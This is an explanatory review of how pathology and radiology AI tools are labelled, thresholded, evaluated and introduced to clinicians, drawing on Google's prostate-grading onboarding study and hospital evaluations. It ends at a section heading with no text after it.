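Albert (2025), in *Working out AI validation and implementation*, reported that a committee of the College of American Pathologists was preparing its own guide to the whole process, from the first idea to monitoring an AI tool in use, and planned to submit it to a journal in 2026.

### Patches, slides and patients

A pathologist reports on a patient, but most models analyse patches of a slide. The team therefore has to decide what the model should label and how to combine the labels. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (2020), a primer, matches the form of the label to the task: boxes for detecting objects, outlines for measuring them, categories for classification and clinical outcomes for prognosis. Outlining every deposit takes a specialist hours. Copying "positive" or "negative" from the pathology report is much quicker, but then the model has to learn which of thousands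 of patches justify the label.

Multiple-instance learning lets a model train on grades for whole slides, without a separate grade for each patch. The model learns how much weight to give each patch when it grades the slide. *Grading of Castleman Disease Histopathology with an Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning Model* (2026) used this technique to grade six features of a rare lymph-node disorder.

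A model with a low error rate on patches can still misclassify most healthy slides. Suppose it wrongly flags one healthy patch in 1,000, a specificity of 99.9%, and a slide has 5,000 patches. A healthy slide will then have five false alarms on average. If the software calls a slide positive whenever it flags any patch, and the errors are independent, it will clear only 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, of healthy slides. Pathologists therefore need to know the specificity for whole slides.

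The team also has to define the classes, and small differences in definition matter. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of diabetic eye disease, found that some specialists were referring patients with fatty deposits anywhere within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, when the limit in the protocol was one (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). These specialists had seen the deposits correctly but were applying a different rule. A model trained on a mixture of labels from both rules would learn a blurred boundary that matches neither.

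The right label for a finding also depends on the decision the model will support. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a US hospital where managers were testing software that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. They relabeled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients moved to the front of the queue. An enlarged heart is not healthy, but the label was only needed to decide who should be seen first.

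### Who supplies the right answer?

Krause's team also compared ways of settling disagreements. Three retina specialists each graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye alone, then discussed the ones they had graded differently until they agreed. Working alone, each specialist found between 74% and 82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88%, and the other 12% were found only through discussion. Because the consensus came from the same three people, the study cannot measure how often all three were wrong.

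| Reference standard | What it can correct | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single reader | Nothing | The reader's oversights and habits become the truth |
| Majority vote of a panel | A slip by one reader | A reader who alone sees a subtle lesion loses the vote |
| Specialist panel that discusses disagreements | Overlooked details and conflicting definitions | The panel may share a mistake or follow its most persuasive member |
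| Later outcome | Mistakes that all the readers made | Some patients have no follow-up, and treatment can change the outcome |

Later outcomes can serve as training labels, but they are often incomplete. Women with a clear mammogram do not normally have a biopsy, so a missed cancer becomes known only if it appears later. One manager in the hospital study said it takes at least a year to find out. The outcome is what a model of drug response should predict, but survival is a poor substitute for tumour grade because survival also depends on age, treatment and other illnesses.

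The reference standard limits what a model can learn. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many training images, but a model will learn a mistake that the labellers make consistently. Errors in the test labels are a harder problem because the model is scored against them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show disease, and a specialist with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 99% labels them all. She marks 78 of the diseased photographs and 9 of the healthy ones as diseased. Scored against her labels, a perfect model would appear to miss 9 of 87 cases and raise 22 false alarms, while a model that copied her exactly would score 100% despite missing 22 diseased photographs.

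Poor test labels can also hide a real improvement. The smallest signs of diabetic eye disease, tiny bulges in blood vessels, could take up less than one pixel in the images that an earlier version of Krause's model used. The team measured the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sharper images raised the AUC for detecting any disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the team scored the model against the consensus reached through discussion, but seemed to help very little when they scored it against the majority vote.

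Because specialists' time is expensive, Krause's team trained its model on more than 1.6 million photographs with cheaper labels and used 3,737 with consensus labels to tune the model's settings. The final model was about as accurate as an individual specialist. The team changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the consensus labels alone helped. Still, a team with few specialist hours would do well to use them on the tuning and test images first.

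Pathologists face the same problem. In the Castleman study, blood and lymph-node pathologists' agreement with the reference ranged from 0.203 to 0.952 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. The model scored 0.560, which is inside the experts' range, but a range that wide is easy to fall within.

When several hospitals supply labels, a drop in accuracy at one of them may come from its slides or from its pathologists' grading habits. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), the protocol for a prostate biopsy study, has one experienced pathologist regrade a sample from every hospital. The hospitals can then be compared, but the standard is one person's grading habits. Another option is to keep the disagreement between graders. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening for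 diabetic retinopathy* (2020) describes a team that modelled each grader separately and combined the predictions, which worked better than modelling an average grader.

Some reference standards favour the software they are meant to test. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026), a study in Wales, experts reviewed only the cases where the algorithm and the original pathologist disagreed. Where they agreed, the original diagnosis stood. This saves a lot of work, but if both missed a cancer, both are scored as correct. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would show how often that happens. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of Ki-67 expression and repeatability in breast cancer* (2022), an algorithm helped produce the standard itself. It counted the cells, three pathologists reviewed its counts, and the result became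 the gold standard for judging several counting methods, one of which used AI. If the algorithm's counts influenced the reviewers, the AI method had an unfair advantage.

### What experts record and how they reach it

Lebovitz's team spent 11 months in the hospital's radiology department in 2019. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also read scans, through the evaluation of five AI tools. One outlined brain tumours, one estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, two assessed breast lesions and the fifth sorted the chest X-rays. The developers had reported high accuracy for all five. At first the managers looked mainly at the AUC and at the qualifications of the experts who had labelled the data. Then they tested the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them. The brain tool, for example, included part of the scalp in its outline of the tumour.

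As the managers looked for reasons, their interest shifted from who had made the labels to how they had been made. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the answer an expert records, from "know-how", the practices the expert uses to reach it, and a label contains only the answer. The developers of the mammography tool had asked radiologists to read each image without the patient's earlier mammograms, so that they had the same information as the software. Radiologists normally compare new images with earlier ones, and one manager said the exercise was "not even close to real practice". The breast ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored clinical information that the managers thought essential.

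Before making a diagnosis, a pathologist may also read the clinical history, compare an earlier biopsy, order another stain or show the slide to a colleague. If the labeller had this information and the model does not, some labels will depend on facts that are missing from the image, and more training cannot recover them. Labelling without this information makes the comparison with the model fairer, but the labels are worse than ordinary diagnoses. The pathologist knows which missing facts could change a diagnosis, and the researcher can test whether adding them improves the model.

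Missing know-how probably does not explain all five disappointments. One tool mistook scalp for tumour, which is a more basic problem, and the managers noted that its developers had used research-quality scans, which were cleaner than the hospital's. The hospital's test labels were also weak. The mammography tool's developers had used biopsy results, but the hospital relied on one radiologist's judgment for most cases. Some of the tool's apparent errors may therefore have been the radiologist's, and one manager said that both had often been wrong.

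The hospital nevertheless went further with three of the tools. One manager called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would improve on it. The managers accepted the chest tool because radiologists would still read every X-ray in full. They were less sure about the two breast tools because they could not tell whether any benefit would justify the risks. Each decision depended on how the tool compared with current practice, which the developers' accuracy figures did not measure.

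### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, and the team must decide how high it has to be before the software calls disease. Suppose the score is the true probability, p, that disease is present, and that correct calls cost nothing. Calling disease has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where C stands for the cost of each error. Calling the slide clear has an expected cost of p × C(miss). The software should therefore call disease when

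p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. If the two are equally harmful, it is 0.50. A team that leaves the threshold at 0.50 because it is the software's default has treated a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary check.

Few pathologists could put a number on the harm of a missed cancer, but they can say how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. If they answer nine, the threshold is again 0.10. The researcher then has to check that the model's scores are probabilities. If a team trains a model on equal numbers of diseased and healthy slides and uses it where only 1% are diseased, the scores will be much too high. Even if the model was well calibrated on the training slides, a score of 0.50 now corresponds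 to about a 1% probability of disease. The score would have to reach about 0.92 before that probability was 10%.

Many teams instead set a target sensitivity and choose the threshold that reaches it on a separate set of images. Krause and colleagues did this for each grade of eye disease, starting with the most severe. They chose a high sensitivity, and in 53 of the 56 cases where the model differed from the consensus by two or more grades, its grade was too severe. They suggested that people review the positive images, which would remove many of the false alarms.

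### When a clinician sees the output

The best threshold changes when the software advises a pathologist who makes the final decision. One reason for a lower threshold is that she can dismiss a false mark in a few seconds but may never look at a deposit the software left unmarked. If she searches the whole slide anyway, though, she will find most deposits without help, and each extra mark adds little.

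The formula can include these effects. Let c be the cost of checking one mark, a the share of false marks she wrongly accepts, and g the amount by which a mark raises her chance of finding a real deposit. Assuming she raises no false alarms in unmarked areas, a mark is worth showing when

p > [c + a × C(false alarm)] / [g × C(miss) + a × C(false alarm)]

If the pathologist accepts every mark without checking, then c = 0, a = 1 and g = 1, and the formula is the same as before. Now suppose the harm is 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.05 for a check, and she accepts a fifth of the false marks. If she looks almost only where the software points, a mark might raise her chance of finding a deposit by 80 percentage points, and the threshold falls to 0.03. If she searches the whole slide carefully, a mark might add only 10 points, and the threshold rises to 0.23. These figures are invented,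 but they show why a team needs to know how pathologists will use the marks before choosing a threshold.

The formula treats each mark separately, which is too simple when there are many marks. If a low threshold produces forty false marks on a slide, the pathologist may start to dismiss marks without looking, and the correct ones will then help her less. IMDRF's draft lists alert fatigue and verification fatigue among the risks of medical AI. For the chest X-ray tool, one manager was content for it to mark too many cases as urgent as long as it missed no urgent ones. But every false alarm at the front of the queue makes other patients wait longer, and if most X-rays are marked urgent, the sorting achieves little.

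### What counts as success

The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. It depends only on how the model ranks cases, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a threshold of 0.10 would give different results. It is useful for comparing models during development, but a high AUC does not mean a model works well at the threshold a hospital has chosen.

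In *Bridging the clinical-computational transparency gap in digital pathology*, Gu, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue that computer scientists need to understand how pathologists will use an algorithm to avoid "clinically meaningless metrics". They also want pathologists to learn enough about models to avoid misinterpreting them, and they call for more accurate comparisons between the two. Accuracy is a misleading measure for one of the six features in the Castleman study, because 59% of the slides had a grade of 0 and a program that always answered 0 would be right that often. The study recommends looking at how far off the grades are.

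*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) says the performance measure should reflect the intended use. For triage, that could be how much sooner pathologists read the urgent cases.

When software is meant to assist a clinician, IMDRF's principles recommend testing the clinician and the software together, which can rank two models differently than testing the models alone. Suppose a pathologist working alone finds 80 of 100 deposits. Model A finds 90, including the same 80 and 10 that she misses. Model B finds only 75, but these include 17 of the 20 she misses. If she keeps her own findings and accepts every correct mark, she will find 90 deposits with model A and 97 with model B.

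## What do pathologists need to know about an algorithm before they use it?

A model that finds the deposits a pathologist misses is most useful if she knows that she tends to miss them and that the model tends to find them. She may know neither when she starts using a new tool. Between 2019 and 2021, a team at Google tried to give pathologists this kind of knowledge about an AI assistant for grading prostate cancer, a process researchers call onboarding. The team interviewed pathologists, wrote training materials for them, changed the model along the way and tested the assistant with 20 pathologists.

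Google's *Using AI to identify the aggressiveness of prostate cancer* explains that many prostate tumours are not aggressive, so doctors take small samples to find out what kind a man has. The pathologist gives the cancer in each sample a Gleason pattern from 3 to 5, with higher numbers for glands that look less normal. If she sees only pattern 3, she writes "3+3", which is grade group 1. If she sees mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4, she writes "3+4", which is grade group 2. A few pattern 4 glands can therefore change a man's treatment, because doctors often just monitor men in grade group 1 but are more likely to suggest surgery or radiotherapy in grade group 2.

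Google's assistant works inside a slide viewer. It overlays the model's predictions on the tissue, and the pathologist can hide them while she looks.

### What the pathologists asked

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them the model's predictions. The pathologists wanted more than the reasons for a particular prediction. They also had questions about the model as a whole:

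- How accurate is it overall, and on tissue that pathologists themselves find difficult?
- What information does it use? Does it have the patient's history, for example?
- Who supplied the labels it learned from, and does it tend to grade high or low?
- What did its developers design it to do? They might have wanted it to work alone or with a pathologist, to find every cancer or to avoid false alarms, or to make up for common human errors.

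The pathologists compared these questions to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they ask for. If a pathologist knows a colleague tends to grade high, she will not be surprised when he calls a borderline biopsy 3+4, but she will take notice if he calls it 3+3. Without similar knowledge of an algorithm, she can't tell how much its grade should change her mind.

The interviews gave the team a list of questions to answer, and the answers were surprisingly hard to find.

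### Why accuracy figures did not help

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that pathologists did not know how to use a model's precision and recall, the machine-learning names for positive predictive value and sensitivity, to decide when to rely on it. This was partly because they did not know how accurate they were themselves on the same kinds of case. If a model grades 80% of some group of biopsies correctly, a pathologist who grades 70% correctly has a reason to rely on it, but one who grades 90% correctly has a reason to keep her own grade.

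The engineers had already begun to compare the model with general pathologists working without it, and found that it was substantially better at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2, where it could help pathologists avoid grading too high. The pathologists had asked for this kind of information, but the accuracy of both sides for each grade was not enough. Accuracy figures don't show whether the errors are too high or too low. They are also calculated from the correct grade, which a pathologist doesn't know when she, starting from her own first impression, grades a case. If she thought a case was grade group 2, she wanted to know how likely she was to be over-grading it, and how likely the model was to be doing so.

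An invented example shows why this is a different question. Suppose a pathologist and a model both grade the same 200 biopsies, 100 from each of the two groups. The pathologist grades 80 correctly in group 1 and 90 in group 2. The model grades 90 correctly in each group, and within each group its errors are unrelated to hers.

| Her impression | Model's grade | Truly group 1 | Truly group 2 | Model correct |
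|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 72 | 1 | 99% |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 2 | 81 | 98% |

When the pathologist grades a biopsy as group 2 and the model grades it as group 1, the model is right two times out of three. When she grades it as group 1 and the model grades it as group 2, the model is right only about half the time. The difference comes from her tendency to grade too high. She could not have learned this from the model's accuracy figures alone, because the model is equally accurate on both groups.

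Following this reasoning, the team advised pathologists who were unsure between grade groups 1 and 2 to "carefully consider" the assistant's suggestion when it predicted group 1, to avoid over-grading. A pathologist can follow this advice without knowing the right answer, because she can tell when she is unsure and can see the assistant's prediction. The advice left the decision to her and gave no rule for cases where the assistant predicted group 2.

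As with the flags in a screening clinic, the value of the advice depends on how common each diagnosis is. In the example, if group 2 cancers were twice as common as group 1 cancers, the model would be right only half the time when the pathologist thinks a cancer is group 2 and the model grades it group 1. The model's grade will also be less useful than the example suggests if the biopsies that make her hesitate are hard for the model too, because its errors will then often coincide with hers. Cai and colleagues do not report how often the model was right in exactly the situation their advice describes.

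### Labels for difficult tissue

Pathologists also asked how the model handled cribriform cancer, in which the cells form sheets with sieve-like holes, and tissue that had been crushed or otherwise damaged. *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, a study of a different grading system, warns that such systems can perform worse when a slide contains artefacts or foreign tissue.

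The Google team could not answer at first. Its experts had labelled the training slides with the Gleason grades the model had to predict, but nobody had recorded which slides contained crushed tissue. The engineers could calculate the model's accuracy for each grade but not for each situation the pathologists had in mind.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness in one of these situations. If a model is right on 95% of ordinary biopsies but only 60% of crushed ones, and one biopsy in 20 is crushed, its overall accuracy is still 93%. The weakness matters most if pathologists struggle with crushed tissue too, because that is where they need the model's help.

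When pathologists first asked for the extra labels, the team did not collect them because labelling would have taken too much of the experts' time. It started later, when the model had almost stopped improving and the engineers suspected that finding the types of case it got wrong could help. The experts then labelled subtypes, such as different forms of Gleason pattern 5, and cases with tissue artefacts. The engineers used the labels mainly to improve the model, but they could now also tell pathologists more about its limits. Cai and colleagues present this change as a result of the onboarding work, but their account suggests that the stalled accuracy was at least as important.

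Even with the right labels, a team may have too few examples to give a useful answer. Suppose 12 of 240 test biopsies are crushed and the model grades 10 of them correctly. Its accuracy on crushed biopsies is then 83%, but with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 98%. It would be more honest to tell pathologists that the team does not yet know how well the model handles crushed tissue than to give them the 83% figure.

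### Strange errors and missing information

The model sometimes made errors that no pathologist would make. For example, it might mark one half of a gland as cancer and the other half as normal. A pathologist who sees this without having been warned about it may stop trusting the model altogether, even if it is right in most other cases.

The engineers knew about many of these errors, but each knew only some, because they worked on different parts of the model and nobody kept a shared list. To write the onboarding materials, the team had to collect what its members remembered. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers record such errors throughout a project.

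Explaining the errors was also difficult. The team found it best to tell pathologists directly that the model had learned to associate visual patterns with diseases and had not learned biology from a textbook, and then to give one or two examples of the odd results. The materials also covered harmless quirks, such as the blocky appearance of the model's predictions. After the trial, a few pathologists said these explanations had prepared them for the assistant's mistakes, and one said she had known it would sometimes highlight artefacts by mistake. However, a pathologist who has learned to expect strange errors might dismiss one that should have made her doubt the model's grade for the whole biopsy. The team did not test for that.

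The wording of a question affected how useful the engineers' answers were. The team wrote a list of questions to help other developers prepare onboarding materials and tried it with another group. When asked what the inputs to their model were, an engineer replied "images and metadata". The team then rewrote the question to ask what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and what the model received that the doctor could not see. This time the engineer explained that the model had no information about how the disease had progressed over time. A pathologist could use that answer, because if she has seen the patient's earlier biopsies, she has information that the model lacks.

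### Misses and false alarms

Pathologists reacted far more strongly to missed tumour than to false alarms, which they expected they could dismiss. The team adjusted the model to put more weight on not missing tumour, which fits the previous section's reasoning about the consequences of errors.

Some pathologists were particularly alarmed by the idea that the assistant might wrongly report Gleason pattern 5, the most severe, because some grades affect a patient's treatment much more than others. Developers therefore need to ask pathologists about the risk of mistaking one grade for another, as well as how many false alarms they would accept for each missed tumour.

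Some pathologists also asked whether the model could concentrate on tissue they found hard to classify, such as artefacts and pre-cancerous changes. The team collected more examples of these and retrained the model on them, so the pathologists' questions changed the model as well as the description of it.

Companies make similar choices in commercial products. Paige, which sells software for prostate biopsies, explains in *AI is Not Here to Replace You* that its tool favours sensitivity and may therefore flag some insignificant cases. The company says that an expert pathologist can recognise these "with a glance". That may be true of many false alarms, but the claim comes from the seller and assumes that the pathologist will check the flagged case rather than simply accept the flag.

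A pathologist should know how developers set a model's threshold for marking tumours, because the threshold changes what the output means. If developers lower it so that the model misses fewer tumours, each mark becomes weaker evidence of cancer, and an unmarked slide becomes stronger evidence that there is none. A pathologist who does not know that the threshold was lowered may trust the marks too much and the unmarked slides too little.

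### Writing the materials early

Cai and colleagues describe the onboarding materials as a boundary object, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's term for something that groups with different methods and aims can all use as a point of reference. A map of a nature reserve, for example, can help both a biologist who studies its birds and an official who decides where to build a road. In the Google project, the boundary object was a set of slides for pathologists, and engineers, designers, product managers and doctors all had to agree on its contents. When a pathologist asked about crushed tissue and no engineer could answer, everyone could see that something was missing from the evaluation.

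The team discovered many of these problems after partly building the model, and then had to relabel data, run new comparisons with pathologists and reconsider what the model should do. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend drafting onboarding materials early in a project. They acknowledge that this is difficult because pathologists cannot realistically test a model until it exists, while developers need to know what pathologists want before building it.

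Their solution is to start by writing the parts that do not depend on the finished model. Before training a model, researchers can measure which biopsies pathologists grade badly. They can then show pathologists a mock introduction to an assistant designed to help with those biopsies, and find out whether anyone would want it. A general explanation of how image models learn can come from an earlier project. The team can describe the new model's weaknesses only after building and testing it.

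This is one team's account of its own work, with no comparison team that developed a model without writing onboarding materials. It shows that the questions exposed gaps in the team's knowledge, but careful interviews or user tests might have exposed the same gaps. Still, drafting a few slides takes much less work than relabelling thousands of biopsies, so other developers risk little by trying it.

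### The trial with 20 pathologists

Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, tested the assistant between October 2019 and January 2020. Twenty general pathologists each graded 240 biopsies from 240 patients, once with the assistant and once without it. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups; one used the assistant for ten biopsies while the other worked without it, and then they swapped. After a washout period of at least four weeks, each group reread the same biopsies under the opposite condition. The reference standard was the majority opinion of pathologists who specialised in urology.

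Before they started, the pathologists went through a set of slides about the assistant. The slides explained how to use the viewer, what data the model had learned from, who had labelled it, where the model and general pathologists were each strong or weak, and how to use the assistant with this in mind. They also received a short summary in each of the eight weeks they read biopsies.

Agreement with the specialists rose from 69.7% without the assistant to 75.3% with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). With the assistant, each pathologist agreed with the specialists on about 13 more biopsies out of 240. For biopsies in grade group 1, where the team had given specific advice, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. The pathologists also worked faster on average, felt more confident and agreed with one another more often.

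These results show that the assistant and the onboarding together were useful under trial conditions, but not how much the onboarding contributed, because all 20 pathologists received it. The onboarding may also have improved their grading without the assistant. One pathologist remembered learning not to over-diagnose 3+4, a lesson that also applies when working alone. If the others applied it too, the scores without the assistant were higher than they would have been without the onboarding, and the trial understated the combined benefit.

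### Did the advice help those who remembered it?

After the trial, 17 of the 20 pathologists answered questions about the onboarding. Many said the advice on grade groups 1 and 2 was the most useful part. Some said they had reconsidered a diagnosis because of it.

Many also thought it important that urology specialists, not general pathologists, had supplied the labels used to test the model. One said that without this information they might have been more inclined to ignore the model and keep their first impression. The information probably made the pathologists trust the assistant more, but it would not have helped them tell which of its grades were right. The hospital managers studied by Lebovitz and colleagues had also valued the labelers' qualifications, but the tools still disappointed them.

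Despite the weekly summaries, only nine of the 17 mentioned the advice on grade groups when asked what they remembered. One pathologist said it was hard to take in all the material before seeing how the tools worked, and another thought they should have reread it after a couple of weeks of use. Cai and colleagues suggest building reminders into pathologists' normal work so that the information appears when they need it.

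They also compared the accuracy of the two groups:

| | With the assistant | Without the assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice (9 pathologists) | 78% | 71% | 7 points |
| Did not mention it (8 pathologists) | 72% | 69% | 3 points |

The pathologists who remembered the advice scored 6 points higher than the others with the assistant (p = 0.003), but only 2 points higher without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). This makes it less likely that they were simply better at grading, because better graders should have done clearly better in both conditions.

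But the researchers did not randomize which pathologists remembered the advice. Those who remembered it may have been more diligent, and so may have studied the assistant's predictions more carefully. They may also have been more willing to follow the assistant in general, which would raise their scores if the assistant was usually right when they disagreed with it. Or the benefit may have come first, since a pathologist who had corrected several grades after looking at the assistant's suggestion would have had a good reason to remember the advice. Cai and colleagues ran the analysis after the trial and say that it cannot establish causation.

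The fact that one comparison was significant and the other was not also does not show that the two groups gained different amounts from the assistant. Showing that requires a test of the difference between the gains, which is 4 points. The published t-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.6 points for the comparison with the assistant and 2.7 for the one without. If the two comparisons were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. They were not independent, because the same pathologists took part in both, so the right test would compare each pathologist's own gain, but Cai and colleagues do not report such a test.

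A more detailed analysis could strengthen the case that the advice worked. If it did, the extra gain should appear mainly in biopsies where pathologists were choosing between grade groups 1 and 2 and the assistant assigned group 1. If the gain was just as large for other biopsies, diligence or a general willingness to follow the assistant would be a better explanation. The analysis should also count how often the advice led pathologists to grade a true group 2 cancer as group 1, because an overall accuracy score does not show this harm. A new trial could go further by giving the advice to a randomly chosen half of the pathologists.

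### Model cards and product labels

Developers already publish information about their models in other forms, such as the model cards that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, what data its developers used and how well it performs for different groups and under different conditions. It could answer several of the questions in the Google interviews, including who labelled the data and what the model's designers intended.

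Detailed descriptions and graphs of performance were mostly not enough for the pathologists in the Google project to decide when to rely on the assistant. Cai and colleagues conclude that model cards might be more useful if they turned such figures into explicit advice. Such advice is hard to write because it depends on the pathologist as well as the model. A developer can report the model's accuracy on grade group 1, but does not know whether the pathologists at a particular hospital tend to grade high or low. The hospital could find out by comparing a sample of their grades with a specialist's.

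Patients may need a different document. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) points out that patients and the relatives who care for them bear the consequences of a clinician's reliance on AI, and that a model card rarely matches their idea of enough transparency. A man about to have surgery may care less about the model's accuracy than about whether a pathologist checked the grade it assigned.

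Product labels state how a company may market a device and what doctors should use it for. According to the medical news site MDedge, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 to supplement a pathologist's review, not replace it. This condition leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist but does not help her decide what to do when the software marks an area she thinks is normal. For that, she needs to know what kinds of tissue cause false alarms.

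### Other evidence on onboarding

A recent scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, identified four commonly studied factors that clearly affect how clinicians work with AI: their prior attitude to AI, their expertise, whether the AI's output could be explained, and whether it was correct. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes, such as their trust in AI, influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations. Onboarding was not one of the four factors, but it could well change what clinicians do if it changes those attitudes.

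The review also found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. Onboarding that only made clinicians more positive about AI could lead them to accept more incorrect advice as well as more correct advice. To find out whether it does, researchers need to record clinicians' attitudes, decisions and accuracy together, which only five of the studies in the review did.

General training about AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which clinicians who had received AI-literacy training still showed automation bias when they made diagnoses with help from a large language model. The training may have reduced the bias without removing it. It also differs from what Google's team provided, since a doctor can understand how AI models work in general without knowing that a particular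 one is good at separating grade group 1 from grade group 2.

Two other studies come closer to testing onboarding, but neither shows whether an introduction to an AI system improves clinicians' decisions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examined how information and examples about a skin-lesion model's performance and limitations affected people's trust in it, but the participants were lay users. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about how to introduce an AI system for stroke rehabilitation. Like the Google interviews, these can only show what clinicians want from an introduction.

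Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to automate this training. Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes their system, which teaches radiologists when to use an AI model's advice. David Sontag, who leads the research, imagines that doctors might one day have to complete such training before they use AI to make treatment decisions. An automated system could be easier to update than a set of slides when the model changes, but someone would still have to label examples of the cases that clinicians and the model get wrong.

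Finding time for the training may be just as difficult. Gu (2024), who also led the Impetus and xPath projects, notes that other researchers have recommended onboarding and better AI literacy to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such methods are hard to fit into routine medical practice. The pathologists in Google's trial had agreed to take part in a study and received weekly reminders. In an ordinary department, a pathologist may get one presentation on the day the software arrives and not see a case it applies to until several months later.

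## Why do image algorithms fail, and which failures can a clinician notice?

Onboarding can warn pathologists only about known weaknesses. An algorithm learns from a limited set of images, and it may fail on a new image that differs from them in a way its developers did not anticipate. Some failures are obvious on the screen, but others look just like correct answers, and a clinician could use the algorithm for years without noticing them.

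### A new scanner, stain or hospital

Two hospitals can produce different-looking images of the same kind of tumour. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining procedures, scanner hardware, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols among the reasons. A pathologist soon gets used to a darker pink stain, but the same difference in colour may change an algorithm's output.

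This may not show up in the AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks cases. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which researchers scanned identical slides on different devices. The models' AUC stayed largely stable, but their calibration, the match between scores and true probabilities, changed with the scanner. Suppose a model gives cancers scores of 0.6 to 0.9, and the hospital's threshold is 0.5. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the AUC stays the same, but the software no longer marks any cancer that used to score below 0.7.

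Correcting for the scanner helps only partly. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used other regions of a slide to estimate how the scanner had changed a model's description of the region of interest. Across two models and five scanners, their correction reduced the average scanner-related difference by 16% to 39%.

### Folds, crushed glands and inflammation

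Preparing a slide can leave artefacts, such as folded or torn tissue and trapped air bubbles. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested software for prostate biopsies on 150 slides from several institutions in India. Some of the researchers work for Qritive, which helped develop the tool. The software separated benign from malignant slides with 98% accuracy and missed none of the 109 cancers. All three of its errors were on benign slides with artefacts. It mistook folded tissue for tumour on two slides and a staining artefact on the third. It assigned two of the three to grade group 5, the most severe.

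The tool also sometimes mistook dense inflammation for Gleason pattern 5. Saraf and colleagues list other features that seemed to make it grade too high, including crushed glands and tangentially cut ones. A tangential cut, through the edge of a gland, may miss the central opening, so a normal or low-grade gland can resemble the poorly formed glands of a more aggressive cancer.

The team had expected some of these problems and labelled 6,563 areas of damaged tissue and 6,839 areas of inflammation for training. But it had labelled 140,775 benign areas, and suspects that this imbalance contributed to the errors. The study also excluded slides with extensive folding, tearing or crushing, so a department that runs every slide through the software should expect more artefact errors than the study found.

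### Rare findings and hidden subgroups

Developers may have too few examples of a rare finding to train a model to detect it. Saraf's team had this problem with necrosis (dead tissue) and labelled it as stroma, the supporting tissue between glands. The team also labelled intraductal carcinoma, which grows inside existing ducts, as Gleason pattern 4. The tool therefore cannot report this cancer separately, although the distinction may matter to the patient's doctors. A pathologist who sees the colour for pattern 4 on the screen has no way of knowing that the software lacks a category for intraductal carcinoma.

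Like the crushed biopsies in the previous section, a rare subtype can also hide inside a good average. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 1,000 cases, and 50 of these belong to a subtype on which it is right only half the time:

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 950 | 925 | 97.4% |
| Rare subtype | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The subtype makes up one case in 20 but accounts for half the errors. A model that misclassified every case of the subtype and no others would also score 95%.

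The prostate tool had this kind of weakness. Its grades agreed well with the specialists' on one form of weighted kappa (0.87), but it correctly graded at most five of the 28 cancers in grade groups 1 and 2, compared with at least 52 of the 81 in groups 3 to 5. Most of its errors were one grade too high. Such errors lower that kappa only slightly but can change the treatment of a man with a low-grade cancer.

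The tool got all four grade group 1 cancers wrong, but four slides is a very small sample. A tool that graded half of such cancers correctly would still get all four wrong about one time in 16.

### Cues that are not the disease

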